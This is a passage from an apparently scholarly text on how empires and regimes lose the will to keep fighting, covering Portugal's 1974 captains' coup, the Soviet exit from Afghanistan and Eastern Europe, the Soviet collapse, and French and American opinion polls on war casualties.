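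Portuguese voters could not end the colonial war, but many of them probably supported it at first. The historian Bruno Cardoso Reis, in a chapter of Jerónimo and Pinto's *The Ends of European Colonial Empires* (2015), finds that attachment to the empire extended well beyond the regime. The opposition's presidential candidate in 1949 insisted that Portugal and its colonies were one nation. António de Almeida Santos, an opponent of Salazar who later helped to end the empire as a minister, thought most people supported Salazar when he sent troops to Angola in 1961. Without free polls or elections, historians cannot say how long that support lasted.

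Salazar's resolve is easier to document. An American envoy who tried to change his mind in 1963 reported that three men ruled Portugal: Vasco da Gama, Prince Henry the Navigator and Salazar. Salazar knew that opinion abroad was moving against colonial rule, but he believed a small country could resist if its government was firm enough. In April 1961 the defence minister and other senior officers, who wanted a political solution in Africa, tried to remove him with discreet American support, but he dismissed them before they could act.

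In December 1961, India seized the Portuguese enclave of Goa in two days. Salazar had ordered the garrison to fight to the end, and when it surrendered instead, he punished its officers and expelled its commander from the army. Officers in Africa remembered this and suspected that the government would blame them too if the war there went badly.

The death toll may also have helped the regime continue. Skórzyński counts 8,290 dead soldiers, of whom 5,797 came from Portugal itself. Relative to population, that is roughly what France lost in Algeria, but spread over thirteen years rather than seven and a half. Local recruits did a growing share of the fighting. The journalist Mickaël Correia, in *Summer reads*, puts African deaths at around 100,000.

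### Deserters, draft evaders and emigrants

Portuguese law distinguished several ways of avoiding the army. A defaulter never came to the medical inspection. A draft evader passed the inspection but did not report for duty. A deserter was already serving and stayed away for more than eight days in a row. The law allowed a stricter limit of three days in wartime, but the authorities kept to the peacetime rule.

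In *Evading the War*, Cardina and Martins (2019) counted 8,639 desertions between February 1961 and December 1973, using military and police archives. There were fewer than 100 a year at first, 300 in 1964, 949 in 1969 and 1,405 in 1973. More than half of all the desertions took place in mainland Portugal, the Azores and Madeira, often while men were on leave before sailing for Africa.

The increase in desertions was probably real, since the annual number rose at least fourteenfold while the force in Africa tripled, but gaps in the records exaggerate it. There are no figures for Mozambique before 1966, although the war there began in 1964. The count also misses much of the navy and air force, the African special units and militias, and the last four months of the dictatorship. It mostly leaves out men who came back or were caught by the police. Between 1970 and 1973, actual desertions made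 up only 42 to 51 per cent of recorded unlawful absences, though some of the other absent men had probably never meant to desert.

Most deserters in Africa were local recruits. In Angola in 1972, 428 local recruits deserted, compared with 85 men from Portugal. A Portuguese conscript who ran away in Angola had no contacts and might be shot by either side or imprisoned in a neighbouring country. The low number of Portuguese deserters is therefore weak evidence of enthusiasm for the war.

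Far more men avoided the army before it could enlist them. Cardina and Martins estimate that about 200,000 of the million young men on the military register never came to the inspection. The share rose from 11.6 per cent in 1961 to over 20 per cent by 1970. Journalists and some historians call these men draft evaders, but in law they were defaulters, and the war was not the only reason they were missing. Large numbers of Portuguese were leaving to work in France and other richer countries. In 1950, before the war, 9.8 per cent missed the inspection. At that rate, about 98,000 of the million would have been absent, which leaves roughly 100,000 absences attributable to the war and the emigration boom together.

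Many of the young Portuguese men who emigrated to places such as Paris left both to find work and to avoid the war. From 1968, military service lasted four years, two of them in Africa. Emigration may have helped the regime for a while, because men who had left could not protest in Portugal.

The army also took in men it distrusted. It normally sent conscripts whom the police had labelled "activists" to a disciplinary company. In 1970 the army minister worried about sending 31 university men there at once, including two doctors and twelve medical students. The police relabelled the men "suspicious characters" so that they could join ordinary units. The Communist Party had told its members in 1967 not to desert individually, with few exceptions. Some of the regime's opponents therefore served alongside the career officers it depended on.

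### The shortage of captains and Decree-Law 353/73

In 1972 the Military Academy had 495 places and only 155 candidates. By March 1973 the army had enough career officers for only half the posts it needed to fill. Those who stayed had often served three two-year combat tours within a decade. The army filled the remaining posts with conscript officers, mostly educated young men doing their compulsory service.

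On 13 July 1973 the government issued Decree-Law 353/73, which let conscript officers who had completed a tour in the war join the permanent officer corps after two semesters at the academy instead of the usual four years. Career captains protested that men with much less training would overtake them in rank. In August the government issued a second decree to calm the senior officers, but it did not satisfy the captains.

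On 21 August, 51 officers met secretly in Bissau, the capital of Portuguese Guinea. On 9 September, 136 captains and lieutenants gathered at a farm near Alcáçovas in southern Portugal. Their cover story was a farewell for a colleague leaving for Africa. In *O Caminho da Liberdade* (Carvalho, Lourenço and Rezola, 2023), Vasco Lourenço, one of the organizers, recalls that most had come to contest the decrees, while others hoped to use the anger to end a senseless war. One of the officers present opposed the decrees even though he would have benefited from them.

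The movement's behaviour that autumn partly supports Lourenço's emphasis on the political motive, though he had every reason to stress it in retrospect. On 21 September, officers in Luanda proposed that everyone sign a letter of resignation, and that the movement submit the letters all at once if the government did not give way. In *O MFA nas Colónias* (2000), Correia, himself an officer in the movement, counts 598 signatures, 230 of them from the three territories at war. In October the government suspended the decrees, replaced the ministers of defence and the army, and then raised officers' pay. The protest kept growing, which suggests that promotion was not the only problem.

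The captains were still far from agreeing on a coup. In a vote whose results they discussed on 1 December, the largest group wanted to stick to military grievances, and overthrowing the government came a close second. A single delegate, who represented 129 paratroopers, decided the result.

The government could have arrested the organizers. Skórzyński thinks it held back because junior and middle-ranking officers were running the war in Africa, and punishing them might have disrupted the fighting. The PIDE was also accustomed to treating the army as a pillar of the regime and relied on its cooperation in the colonies.

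### Spínola's book and the coup

In January 1974 guerrillas in Mozambique killed a settler's wife, and white crowds in the city of Beira turned on the army, calling it passive and cowardly. About 350 officers serving in Mozambique signed a protest. They argued that the army's job was to give the government time to find a political solution, and the government had not found one. The settlers probably wanted a more aggressive war, but they made the officers less willing to fight for them.

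General António de Spínola had commanded the forces in Guinea and was now deputy chief of the armed forces. His book *Portugal e o Futuro*, published on 22 February, argued that Portugal could not win by military means alone and should turn the empire into a federation of self-governing territories. The defence minister had approved the book for publication without reading it. Many captains already wanted to go further than a federation, but a famous general had now publicly said that force would not settle the war.

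Caetano seems to have wavered. He summoned Spínola and the chief of the armed forces, General Francisco da Costa Gomes, and suggested that they take power legally. They declined. He then offered his resignation, which President Américo Tomás refused. After that he told parliament that there would be no negotiations with the independence movements, and the deputies backed him unanimously. When the two generals stayed away from a loyalty ceremony in March, he dismissed them.

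On 5 March, delegates of the captains' movement met in Cascais, near Lisbon, and 111 army officers endorsed a manifesto. It demanded a political solution that took account of Africans' wish for self-determination, and it argued that only a democratic government could provide one. It did not mention promotions. The movement soon took the name Armed Forces Movement (MFA).

A first coup attempt failed on 16 March, when fewer than 200 men marched on Lisbon from Caldas da Rainha and no other unit joined them. The Harvard Crimson's contemporary report, *Portugal Seizes 30 Insurgent Officers*, described the rebel officers as supporters of Spínola. The government arrested about 180 soldiers but left most of the network intact. Major Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho, who had watched how the loyal troops responded, planned the next attempt in detail.

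He had about 5,000 men from 27 units. In the early hours of 25 April they took the radio and television stations, the airport and the military headquarters in Lisbon. At a quarter past three the rebels overheard the army minister tell the defence minister by telephone that everything was under control. The troops the government sent to stop them changed sides, a frigate's crew refused to fire on them, and no military unit used its weapons to save the regime. Caetano surrendered to Spínola that evening.

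Most officers took no part in the coup. Varela (2012), in *one, two, three MFA*, cites a survey in which 703 of the army's 4,165 career officers, about 17 per cent, joined it, and four-fifths of those were captains or majors. The rest may have opposed the coup, quietly approved of it or waited to see who won, but hardly any of them would fight for the government, which was enough for the coup to succeed.

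The coup left the colonies' future undecided. Spínola became president and wanted a ceasefire first, followed by a slow process that might keep some link with Portugal. The independence movements wanted Portugal to recognize their right to independence before they stopped fighting. Meanwhile crowds in Lisbon were demanding that not one more soldier go to the colonies, and troops already there wondered whether anybody would replace them. Local units began to arrange their own truces with the guerrillas. As in Algeria, the prospect of withdrawal probably made soldiers less willing to fight. In July a new law accepted the colonies' right to independence, and Spínola resigned at the end of September.

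### Was Portugal losing?

Generals who had wanted to continue the war later published a book called *África. A Vitória Traída* ("The Betrayed Victory"). Varela describes the captains behind the coup as men who no longer wanted to fight in a war they thought lost. Each side had an interest in its version, since the coup looks much more like treason if Portugal was winning. Whether it was winning differed by territory.

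| Territory | Military position in early 1974 | Recorded desertions, 1961–1973 | Signed resignations, autumn 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea-Bissau | Border garrisons in serious danger | 214 | 50 |
| Mozambique | Guerrillas moving into the settled centre | 1,227 | 60 |
| Angola | Guerrillas weak and divided | 2,257 | 120 |
| Portugal and the Atlantic islands | No fighting | 4,941 | 368 |

The generals' case is weakest in Guinea. In 1973 guerrillas of the PAIGC, the independence movement, began shooting down aircraft with Soviet missiles, which made it harder to supply remote posts and evacuate the wounded. That May the army abandoned Guileje, an important border base. Cardoso Reis thinks several other bases were close to becoming a Portuguese Dien Bien Phu. Portugal still held Bissau and the main towns, so this was not yet strictly a military defeat, but it might well have become one within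 a year or two.

Portugal's position in Mozambique was getting worse but was not close to collapse. FRELIMO guerrillas had spread from the far north towards the more heavily settled centre, and the army could not stop them. The army still controlled the cities and could probably have held them for years.

Portugal was not losing in Angola, the largest and richest of the three colonies where it was fighting. Three rival movements there fought each other as well as the Portuguese, and none threatened a major town. The captains would have found it hard to call the war lost based on Angola alone.

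Officers served repeated tours in different territories, so experience of the army's worst war, in Guinea, spread through the whole officer corps. Correia notes that most of the officers in Portugal who joined an early protest in June 1973 had served in Guinea. The war there could therefore weaken the army's willingness to hold Angola even while Angola was quiet.

Desertions and resignations were lowest where the fighting was worst. This pattern mostly reflects the size of each force and how easily men could meet or get away, so neither figure is a reliable direct measure of war-weariness.

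Angola also shows how having a home in a colony could affect an officer's resolve. Officers there had suggested the mass resignations, but in early 1974 their branch of the movement fell behind the others and dealt almost entirely with career matters. Correia attributes this to the many members who had volunteered for repeated tours in Luanda, where their wives worked and their children went to school. They had more to lose from independence than a captain in Bissau who was waiting to go home.

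### The rulers' resolve and the army's

Caetano's government never decided to leave Africa. Caetano had private doubts and tried to resign, but he would not negotiate even over Guinea, the least valuable of the three territories. In his memoirs he defended having told Spínola that an honourable military defeat there would be better than an agreement with the guerrillas, because an agreement would open the way to talks about the other colonies. According to Skórzyński, military spending took more than 40 per cent of the budget by the end of the 1960s. The government kept paying for the wars until it fell.

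In Portugal, the captains and majors who carried out colonial policy lost the will to continue it, whereas in Britain and France the people in charge changed the policy themselves, whatever their reasons. Censorship and false elections had protected the Portuguese government from its voters, but it still needed several thousand trained officers to go back to Africa every few years. Decree-Law 353/73, which set off the officers' revolt, was an attempt to find more of them.

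The Portuguese case supports Mack's view that a regime can divide from within even when the public has no say. Merom could reply that Portugal was heading for a military defeat in Guinea, which is how he expects dictatorships to lose small wars. That would explain Guinea but not Angola, which Portugal gave up while it still had the military advantage.

The captains deserve only part of the credit. Cardoso Reis cites the historian Norrie MacQueen, who argues that the image of the MFA as a "fourth liberation movement" conveniently hid the army's loss of the colonies. The officer shortage, the repeated tours and the danger in Guinea all arose because Africans had kept fighting for more than a decade. They had made service in the Portuguese army so unattractive that the regime could no longer find enough officers or rely on the ones it had, although they had not defeated the army as a whole in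 the field.

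## Records of decisions: the Soviet Union

The Portuguese dictatorship kept fighting until its own officers removed it. In Moscow, the leaders themselves decided to bring the army home from Afghanistan, and the last troops left in February 1989. Later that year the communist parties of Eastern Europe lost power while the Soviet soldiers stationed there stayed in their barracks. In December 1991 the Soviet Union broke up. All this happened within three years, but Moscow's will to keep control differed from case to case. The Politburo, the committee that ran the Communist Party and through it the country, chose to leave Afghanistan and not to fight for Eastern Europe, but Moscow used troops several times to keep the republics.

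### Afghanistan: a war the army could have continued

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, killed its communist leader, Hafizullah Amin, and replaced him with another communist, Babrak Karmal. Soviet leaders wanted to stabilize a government that faced uprisings in much of the country. The troops were soon fighting the mujahideen, Islamic guerrillas with bases in Pakistan and money and weapons from the United States and Saudi Arabia.

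*A Long Goodbye* (Kalinovsky 2009), a study of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, puts the Soviet force at about 100,000 men, rising to 120,000 around the time Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985. This was a small commitment for a country of about 280 million people. France, with a sixth of that population, had sent up to 500,000 men to Algeria. The official Soviet count was 13,826 dead and nearly 50,000 wounded, although a book by the General Staff gives 26,000 dead. Estimates of Afghan deaths range from about half a million to two million.

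The war was also cheap relative to what Moscow spent on its forces. State planners put the combined cost of the fighting and military aid to Kabul at 1.6 billion roubles in 1984 and 4.1 billion in 1987. The 1987 figure was about 5 per cent of the 77 billion rouble military budget that Gorbachev made public in 1989, and the real budget was probably larger. Kalinovsky's total of $7.5 billion for 1984–1987 looks too low, because he converts the rouble at 65 cents when it was officially worth more than a dollar.

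Soviet leaders plainly thought the war in Afghanistan was expensive, but they decided to leave before they had a reliable figure for its cost. In January 1987 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Politburo that Afghanistan cost a billion roubles a year and that the prime minister had no data (Wilson Center, *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 21-22 January 1987 (Excerpt)*, 1987). Sixteen months later the party leadership gave party members a figure of 5 billion a year in a confidential letter (National Security Archive, *CC CPSU Letter on Afghanistan*, 1988).

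Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, told the Politburo in November 1986 that the army could hold the situation in Afghanistan at its present level. But "we have lost the battle for the Afghan people," he said, according to the official record, the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Meeting Minutes (excerpt)* (1986). He said that Soviet soldiers had at some point occupied every piece of the country, and that the Kabul government had nearly 300,000 soldiers and police of its own. Yet the rebels held most of the territory, and 50,000 Soviet soldiers could not close the border with Pakistan.

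Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev also took notes of the meeting. In his version, *Politburo on Afghanistan* (Chernyaev 1986), Akhromeyev says that the battle was lost and that most Afghans now supported the other side. Chernyaev was eager to end the war and may have kept the harshest phrases. But in both versions the army could go anywhere and could not keep control, which is not military defeat as defined here.

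The American Stinger missiles that the guerrillas began firing at aircraft in September 1986 came too late to explain the Soviet decision to leave Afghanistan. *Afghanistan and the Soviet Withdrawal 1989* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2009) dates that decision, in principle, to 17 October 1985. Kalinovsky adds that Soviet pilots adapted to the missiles by flying at night, very low or very high, which made their bombing less accurate.

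Ordinary people were tired of the war in Afghanistan but had few ways to act on it. The government kept press coverage to a minimum and restricted what families could put on soldiers' gravestones. No broad anti-war movement appeared, and Kalinovsky thinks the leadership could have withstood the families' anger. War-weariness affected policy because Gorbachev, the new leader, could use it to win support for a withdrawal. At the October 1985 meeting, he read his Politburo colleagues letters from the public, some of which blamed them directly. The letters helped him get their silent consent.

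### Why leaving took so long

Gorbachev told Karmal in October 1985 that Moscow would keep sending him arms but not troops. Karmal, who had expected the army to stay in Afghanistan for years, replied that if it left now, Moscow would have to send a million soldiers next time. Gorbachev did not announce a withdrawal date until February 1988. More than 3,000 Soviet soldiers died after the Politburo had agreed to withdraw.

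One reason was what allies might think. The Wilson Center's *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 23 February 1987 (Excerpt)* (1987) show Gorbachev worrying about India, Africa and Moscow's reputation among national liberation movements. He also worried about opinion at home, because a million soldiers had served in Afghanistan and people would ask what the dead had died for. In openDemocracy's *Leaving Afghanistan* (2014), Kalinovsky calls this the logic of sunk costs, in which past losses become a reason to accept more.

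Soviet leaders also kept thinking that one more measure might work. In 1986 they replaced Karmal with Najibullah, the former head of the Afghan secret police, who launched a policy of "national reconciliation" with the rebels. Both he and the policy needed time, which the Soviet army provided. Officials in Kabul had an incentive to report progress because they were reporting on their own work. The KGB (the Soviet security service) and the army backed rival Afghan factions, and Afghan communists played the two institutions off against each other.

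Kalinovsky thinks Gorbachev may have missed an early chance to leave Afghanistan. In December 1985 President Reagan wrote that he would help a withdrawal in any reasonable way. Jack Matlock, an adviser to Reagan and later ambassador in Moscow, recalled that Washington was then prepared to stop arming the rebels if Soviet troops left. Gorbachev did not take up the offer. Matlock was speaking more than twenty years later, so his account of what Washington would have done is not conclusive.

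The Soviet Union could delay this long because its casualties and spending in the war were low. A government that was losing 5,000 men a year, or spending a fifth of its budget on the war, could hardly have spent three years trying out Afghan leaders. Unlike the ruler in the earlier example, Soviet leaders decided in 1985 that the war was no longer worth it but stayed, because each extra year seemed bearable and leaving badly seemed worse.

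In November 1986 Gorbachev warned that the war in Afghanistan could last another 20 or 30 years on its present course, and he set a limit of two years. The following February he ruled out a large escalation. According to the Wilson Center's *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 26 February 1987 (Excerpt)* (1987), he said that the Soviet Union could send another 200,000 troops, but this would be the "collapse of our whole cause". He probably meant his reforms at home and better relations with the West, which mattered far more to him than Kabul did.

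By the end of 1987, national reconciliation had stalled, Najibullah had disappointed Gorbachev, and relations with Washington were improving quickly. Gorbachev accepted that he might have to withdraw from Afghanistan without a settlement that protected his ally. Kalinovsky cites with approval the RAND analyst Tad Daley, who argued that the leaders' view of the costs of staying had changed dramatically, although the tangible costs had not.

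The Soviet commanders did not resist the withdrawal from Afghanistan, unlike the French generals of 1961. When Najibullah begged for help in January 1989, the reformer Shevardnadze wanted to keep some troops there or slow the withdrawal, but the military leadership insisted on leaving completely. The Soviet leaders had overestimated the danger of leaving. Najibullah's army repelled a major attack on Jalalabad that spring, and his government survived until April 1992, about four months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

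### Eastern Europe: the army stays in its barracks

The Soviet Union had more than half a million soldiers in Eastern Europe in 1989. It had used troops in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. After 1968 it claimed the right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger, which Western writers called the Brezhnev Doctrine.

In June 1989 the independent trade union Solidarity won almost every seat it could contest in Poland's partly free elections. By September Poland had a non-communist prime minister, and Gorbachev had raised no objection. Hungary let East Germans cross its border to the West, the Berlin Wall opened in November, and the Czechoslovak government gave way to crowds in Prague. When fighting broke out in Romania in December, the American secretary of state said publicly that the United States would not object if Soviet forces intervened on the side of the revolution,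 but the Soviet government still declined to send them.

Soviet leaders were already becoming less willing to intervene abroad before Gorbachev took power. During the Polish crisis of 1980–1981, the KGB chairman Yuri Andropov, who had favoured the invasions of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, said that the quota of interventions abroad was exhausted. Kalinovsky links this directly to the trouble in Afghanistan. But the Polish army declared martial law in December 1981, so the Politburo never had to choose between invading Poland and losing it.

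Money had become a serious problem by 1989. The world oil price roughly halved in 1986, and oil was the main source of hard currency for Soviet grain imports. Gorbachev complained in a speech that prices had fallen "four or five times", which exaggerates the lasting fall, and announced a 14.2 per cent cut in military spending (Sikh Heritage Education, 1989). The satellites owed large sums to Western banks and governments. On 1 November 1989 the new East German leader, Egon Krenz, told Gorbachev that his country's foreign debt would reach $26.5 billion by the end of the year. Gorbachev was astonished and had no money to offer.

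Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms in 1992, later argued that Moscow could not use force because it needed Western credit. An invasion would have endangered such loans, but Gorbachev had told the United Nations in December 1988, before the credit shortage reached its worst point, that every country was free to choose its own system. Economists dispute the size of Moscow's subsidies to the satellites, and these subsidies also do not fully explain the timing. Because oil prices within the bloc lagged behind world prices, the satellites no longer got a large discount after world oil prices crashed in 1986.

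The theory of unequal stakes explains more here. By 1989 Gorbachev was introducing reforms like those Soviet leaders had feared in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and an invasion would have handed power to his opponents in the party. Experts at a Moscow institute warned the Politburo member Alexander Yakovlev in February 1989 that intervention would end the reforms and destroy trust abroad without saving the East European regimes. Nuclear weapons also protected the Soviet Union from invasion, which made a belt of satellites less valuable than it had been in 1945.

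Gorbachev seems to have expected reformed communist parties to survive and Moscow to keep much of its influence. British officials had similarly hoped to keep influence through friendly governments in Africa. Some of what looks like a loss of will was therefore a misjudgement, but Gorbachev still did not send troops when his mistake became obvious in the autumn of 1989.

### Did decline or new ideas end the empire?

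Political scientists have argued about how much choice Gorbachev had. Brooks and Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that material decline pushed Moscow towards retrenchment and that the new ideas of the 1980s were largely a response to that decline. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and fell sharply from the mid-1970s. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy, a wider gap than the one between Germany and Britain that had alarmed British leaders before the First World War.

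Brooks and Wohlforth put Soviet defence spending at 15 to 20 per cent of GDP in the early 1980s, at least four times the American level. France and Portugal had spent around 3 per cent of GDP on their late colonial wars and empires, though the Soviet figure covers the whole rivalry with the United States. Soviet industry was also falling behind in electronics. It produced 51,000 personal computers in 1987, while American firms made more than 8 million. In October 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

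The order of events is some of their best evidence. Brezhnev and his two successors had already restrained military spending. Gorbachev at first increased it, hoping that faster growth would pay for everything. He turned to radical changes in foreign policy only around 1988, when that plan had failed. If ideas had driven policy independently, one might have expected these changes sooner.

English (2002) objects in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that this account neglects the influence of Gorbachev and the "new thinkers" around him. His earlier book, *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000), follows a generation of liberal academics and policy advisers, including Chernyaev, whose outlook formed after Stalin's death in 1953 through contact with Western books and people. Many of their ideas predated the slowdown of the mid-1970s, so decline cannot have produced them,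 though it may explain why a general secretary finally listened. The economist Bryan Caplan also gives weight to Soviet officials' loss of faith.

Brooks and Wohlforth discuss whether hard-liners had an alternative to retrenchment in their reply, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*. In their original article, they emphasize that even conservatives recognized the decline. The people they cite include Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff, who acknowledged that the Americans had achieved a technological revolution.

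But Boldin knew the same economic facts and still joined the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev, which tried to hold the Soviet Union together by emergency rule. His example suggests that decline made cuts hard to avoid but did not determine how much Soviet leaders would give up or whether they would use force. Leaders who shared Boldin's views might have left Afghanistan and reduced the army but still defended East Germany.

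Suri (2024), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, argues that any persuasive explanation must include both leaders and economic and social change. Kramer, in *Ideology and the Cold War*, doubts that opening every archive would settle the question. The Politburo notes support his doubt, because when Gorbachev told colleagues that they could not afford something, he was both describing the budget and deciding what to spend it on.

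### Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius

Gorbachev intended to keep the republics. He believed a looser union could satisfy most of them, and when it did not, Moscow used troops.

| Place and date | Occasion | Civilian deaths | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi, April 1989 | Demonstrations for Georgian independence | About 20 | Supporters of independence won Georgia's election in 1990 |
| Baku, January 1990 | Attacks on Armenians and a growing nationalist movement in Azerbaijan | More than 130 | Communist leaders kept power, and Azerbaijan stayed in the union until the August coup |
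| Vilnius, January 1991 | Lithuania's declaration of independence the previous March | 14 | Nine in ten voters backed independence in February |

The army won each of these confrontations within hours. In Azerbaijan, where it used the most force, repression worked for a time. Elsewhere Moscow stopped after one night of violence, which enraged people but was too little to frighten them into obedience.

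Gorbachev denied having ordered the attacks in Tbilisi and Vilnius. After Tbilisi, the new Soviet parliament investigated the killings and criticized the generals. Many officers concluded that politicians would send them against civilians and then blame them for the result, much as Portuguese officers had feared after Goa. Large-scale repression would have needed a leader willing to take responsibility for it. Gorbachev would also have lost Western aid and most of his liberal supporters. He never tried it, so nobody can say whether it would have succeeded.

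### The August coup and Russia's exit

Russia was the largest republic, with about half the Soviet population and most of the oil. In June 1990 its parliament, under Boris Yeltsin, declared that Russian laws took precedence over Soviet ones. Yeltsin and his allies complained that Russia was subsidizing the other republics. After the killings in Vilnius, he flew to Estonia, recognized the sovereignty of the Baltic republics and appealed to Russian soldiers not to act against civilians. In June 1991 Russian voters elected him president.

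There was no general wish to end the Soviet Union. In a referendum in March 1991, 76 per cent of voters in the nine republics that took part wanted to keep it in a renewed form, though the other six republics refused to hold the vote. Gorbachev then negotiated a treaty that would have moved most power to the republics, and he planned to begin signing it on 20 August.

On 18 August a group that included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and the next morning it sent tanks into Moscow. Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for resistance, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the building. Three young men died in the streets. Commanders of the KGB's special forces balked at storming the parliament, several generals sided with Yeltsin, and on 21 August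 the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city.

The plotters had tried to save the union but destroyed what remained of its authority. Yeltsin suspended the Communist Party's activities in Russia, and his government began taking over Soviet ministries and finances. More than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence on 1 December. A week later, Yeltsin and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

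The end of the Soviet Union was only partly a withdrawal. If Russia was the metropole, its leaders did withdraw, and they could leave on excellent terms because they kept a large state, most of its wealth and its nuclear weapons. They gave up the other republics partly to get rid of Gorbachev, and no British or French government had a comparable motive for leaving Africa. The Soviet government had no home country to retreat to. It lost its territory, taxes and army to the republics, including Russia, where it was based.

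The coup fits poorly with the prediction that rulers with nowhere to go will fight hardest. The plotters stood to lose everything, yet they gave up in three days. The people they depended on had less to lose. An officer could go on serving under Yeltsin, and party bosses in several republics became presidents of independent states. The Russian government that let the Soviet republics go later fought to keep Chechnya, which lay inside Russia's borders.

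### Did the Afghan war break the union?

In a 1999 article in the *Review of International Studies*, Rafael Reuveny and Aseem Prakash argued that the war in Afghanistan was a key cause of the Soviet collapse, though not the only one. They thought it had made leaders doubt that force could hold the empire together, discredited the army, given non-Russians a shared grievance against a war they saw as Russian, and produced veterans' groups and critical journalism that weakened the party's control.

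Their point about leaders' doubts fits Andropov's remark during the Polish crisis, but Moscow's later use of troops in three republics shows that those doubts had limits. Kalinovsky rejects the larger claim. He accepts that the war led to widespread draft evasion but denies that it critically damaged the army as an institution, and he attributes most of the criticism the army faced after 1989 to freer speech and general disillusionment with the state. Brooks and Wohlforth cite an estimate that draft evasion was already rising before the invasion, with the share of young men trying to avoid service growing from 27 per cent in 1964–1973 to 38 per cent in 1974–1978.

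There is also little evidence of a shared grievance over the war. In June 1985 Chechen recruits clashed with officers over being sent to fight fellow Muslims, and some unofficial clergy in Tajikistan refused Muslim burial to soldiers killed in Afghanistan. But the Muslim republics of Central Asia, which lay closest to the war, were among the last to leave the union. The Baltic republics led the way, and their main complaint was that Moscow had annexed them in 1940.

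## Surveys and draft studies on casualties and support for war

Nobody polled Soviet citizens about the war in Afghanistan in its first years, so historians must infer the public mood from letters and draft evasion. The evidence for Algeria is much better. Ifop, the French polling institute, was asking about Algeria's status by October 1955, less than a year into the war, and kept asking about the country after independence.

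### French opinion before and after September 1959

Ifop's *De 1955 à 1959, l'évolution de l'opinion sur la situation en Algérie* (2014) reprints the early polls. The remaining respondents in each row of the table gave no opinion.

| Date | Question | Towards separation | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1955 | A looser tie, or French departments as before? | 26% | 47% |
| April 1956 | The same | 33% | 40% |
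| September 1957 | The same, slightly reworded | 40% | 36% |
| August 1958 | Will France have to grant independence sooner or later? | 41% | 36% |
| February 1959 | The same | 51% | 29% |

De Gaulle offered Algerians self-determination in September 1959, seven months after the last of these polls. Before he publicly raised the possibility of independence, half the public had therefore already accepted that it would come. In February 1959, 52 per cent also favoured negotiating with the FLN, and 27 per cent were against.

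Some French people accepted that Algeria would become independent without wanting it. In August 1958, 52 per cent thought it would be good to give Algeria's Muslims the same rights and duties as the French, but about a third of them still expected eventual independence. Opinion also fluctuated. After de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, the share who expected Algeria to be French in ten years rose from 27 to 42 per cent. When Ifop made people choose between independence and crushing the rebellion, they split 39 to 39 in April 1956, 45 to 23 that July, and 38 to 36 a year later.

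The public mostly followed de Gaulle on how to leave Algeria. Support for talks with the FLN had reached about three-quarters by the spring of 1961, according to Ifop's *Accords d'Evian* (2012). Approval of his Algerian policy rose from 64 per cent in February 1962 to 76 per cent on 27 March, nine days after the agreement at Évian. The historian Julian Jackson, quoted in Éduscol's *Guerre d'Algérie*, thinks de Gaulle's achievement was less to grant independence than to convince the public of it. The polls suggest that much of the public was already partly convinced before he began.

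The two referendums measure opinion less precisely. In January 1961, 75 per cent of valid votes approved self-determination. Time reported that few people could make sense of the propositions, and that de Gaulle had turned the vote into a personal plebiscite to approve his future acts in advance. The Communist Party campaigned for "no" because it wanted direct talks with the FLN, so a "no" was not always a vote for French Algeria. In April 1962 the party campaigned for "yes". *Référendum sur l'indépendance de l'Algérie* reproduces the official count of 17.9 million to 1.8 million, or 91 per cent in favour. Part of the rise from 75 to 91 per cent therefore came from people who had already wanted France to leave Algeria.

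Residents of Algeria could not vote in the April 1962 referendum, but they had voted in the one held in January 1961. In the city of Oran, where most voters were European, more than 73,000 voted against and fewer than 12,000 in favour, according to Tribune socialiste (1961). People in France did not have the same stake in the outcome as the settlers. In August 1961, 69 per cent said they would object to contributing towards compensation if Algeria expelled its French inhabitants. The following April, 53 per cent said they felt little or no solidarity with them.

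In April 1956, the month Mollet ordered his large recall of reservists, Ifop asked what sacrifices people would accept for the war. To restore peace in Algeria, 34 per cent would accept higher taxes and 48 per cent would not. Sending most of the conscripts there had the support of 37 per cent, with 48 per cent opposed, but Mollet went ahead. About a third of respondents rejected every sacrifice that Ifop listed, and 68 per cent of that group preferred negotiating independence to using every military means. They may have opposed the war because of the sacrifices it would require, or rejected the sacrifices because they already opposed the war. Ifop also did not ask in these polls how many deaths people would tolerate, so the results can't isolate the effect of casualties.

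### Mueller's logarithm

Throughout the wars in Korea and Vietnam, Gallup and other pollsters asked Americans nearly the same question, whether sending troops was a mistake. Mueller (1971), in *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam*, found that support fell with the logarithm of American casualties in a remarkably similar pattern in both wars.

A logarithm to base 10 rises by one each time a number grows tenfold. For the Korean polls that best match the Vietnam ones, Mueller's equation is roughly: support = 117.4 − 15.5 × log(casualties). It gives these figures:

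| Total American casualties | log | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 40% |

In Mueller's equation, support for the war falls by about 15 percentage points as casualties rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and by about another 15 as they rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Each doubling of casualties lowers support by four to five points. The equation only works within the range of casualties Mueller had data for; at a single casualty, it predicts that 117 per cent of the public will support the war.

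Mueller's explanation, quoted by Econlib, is that reluctant supporters drop out quickly and leave a more committed core. If he is right, a government loses most of its public support early, and each further death does less political damage. That would help explain why governments can continue a war for years after the public has turned against it.

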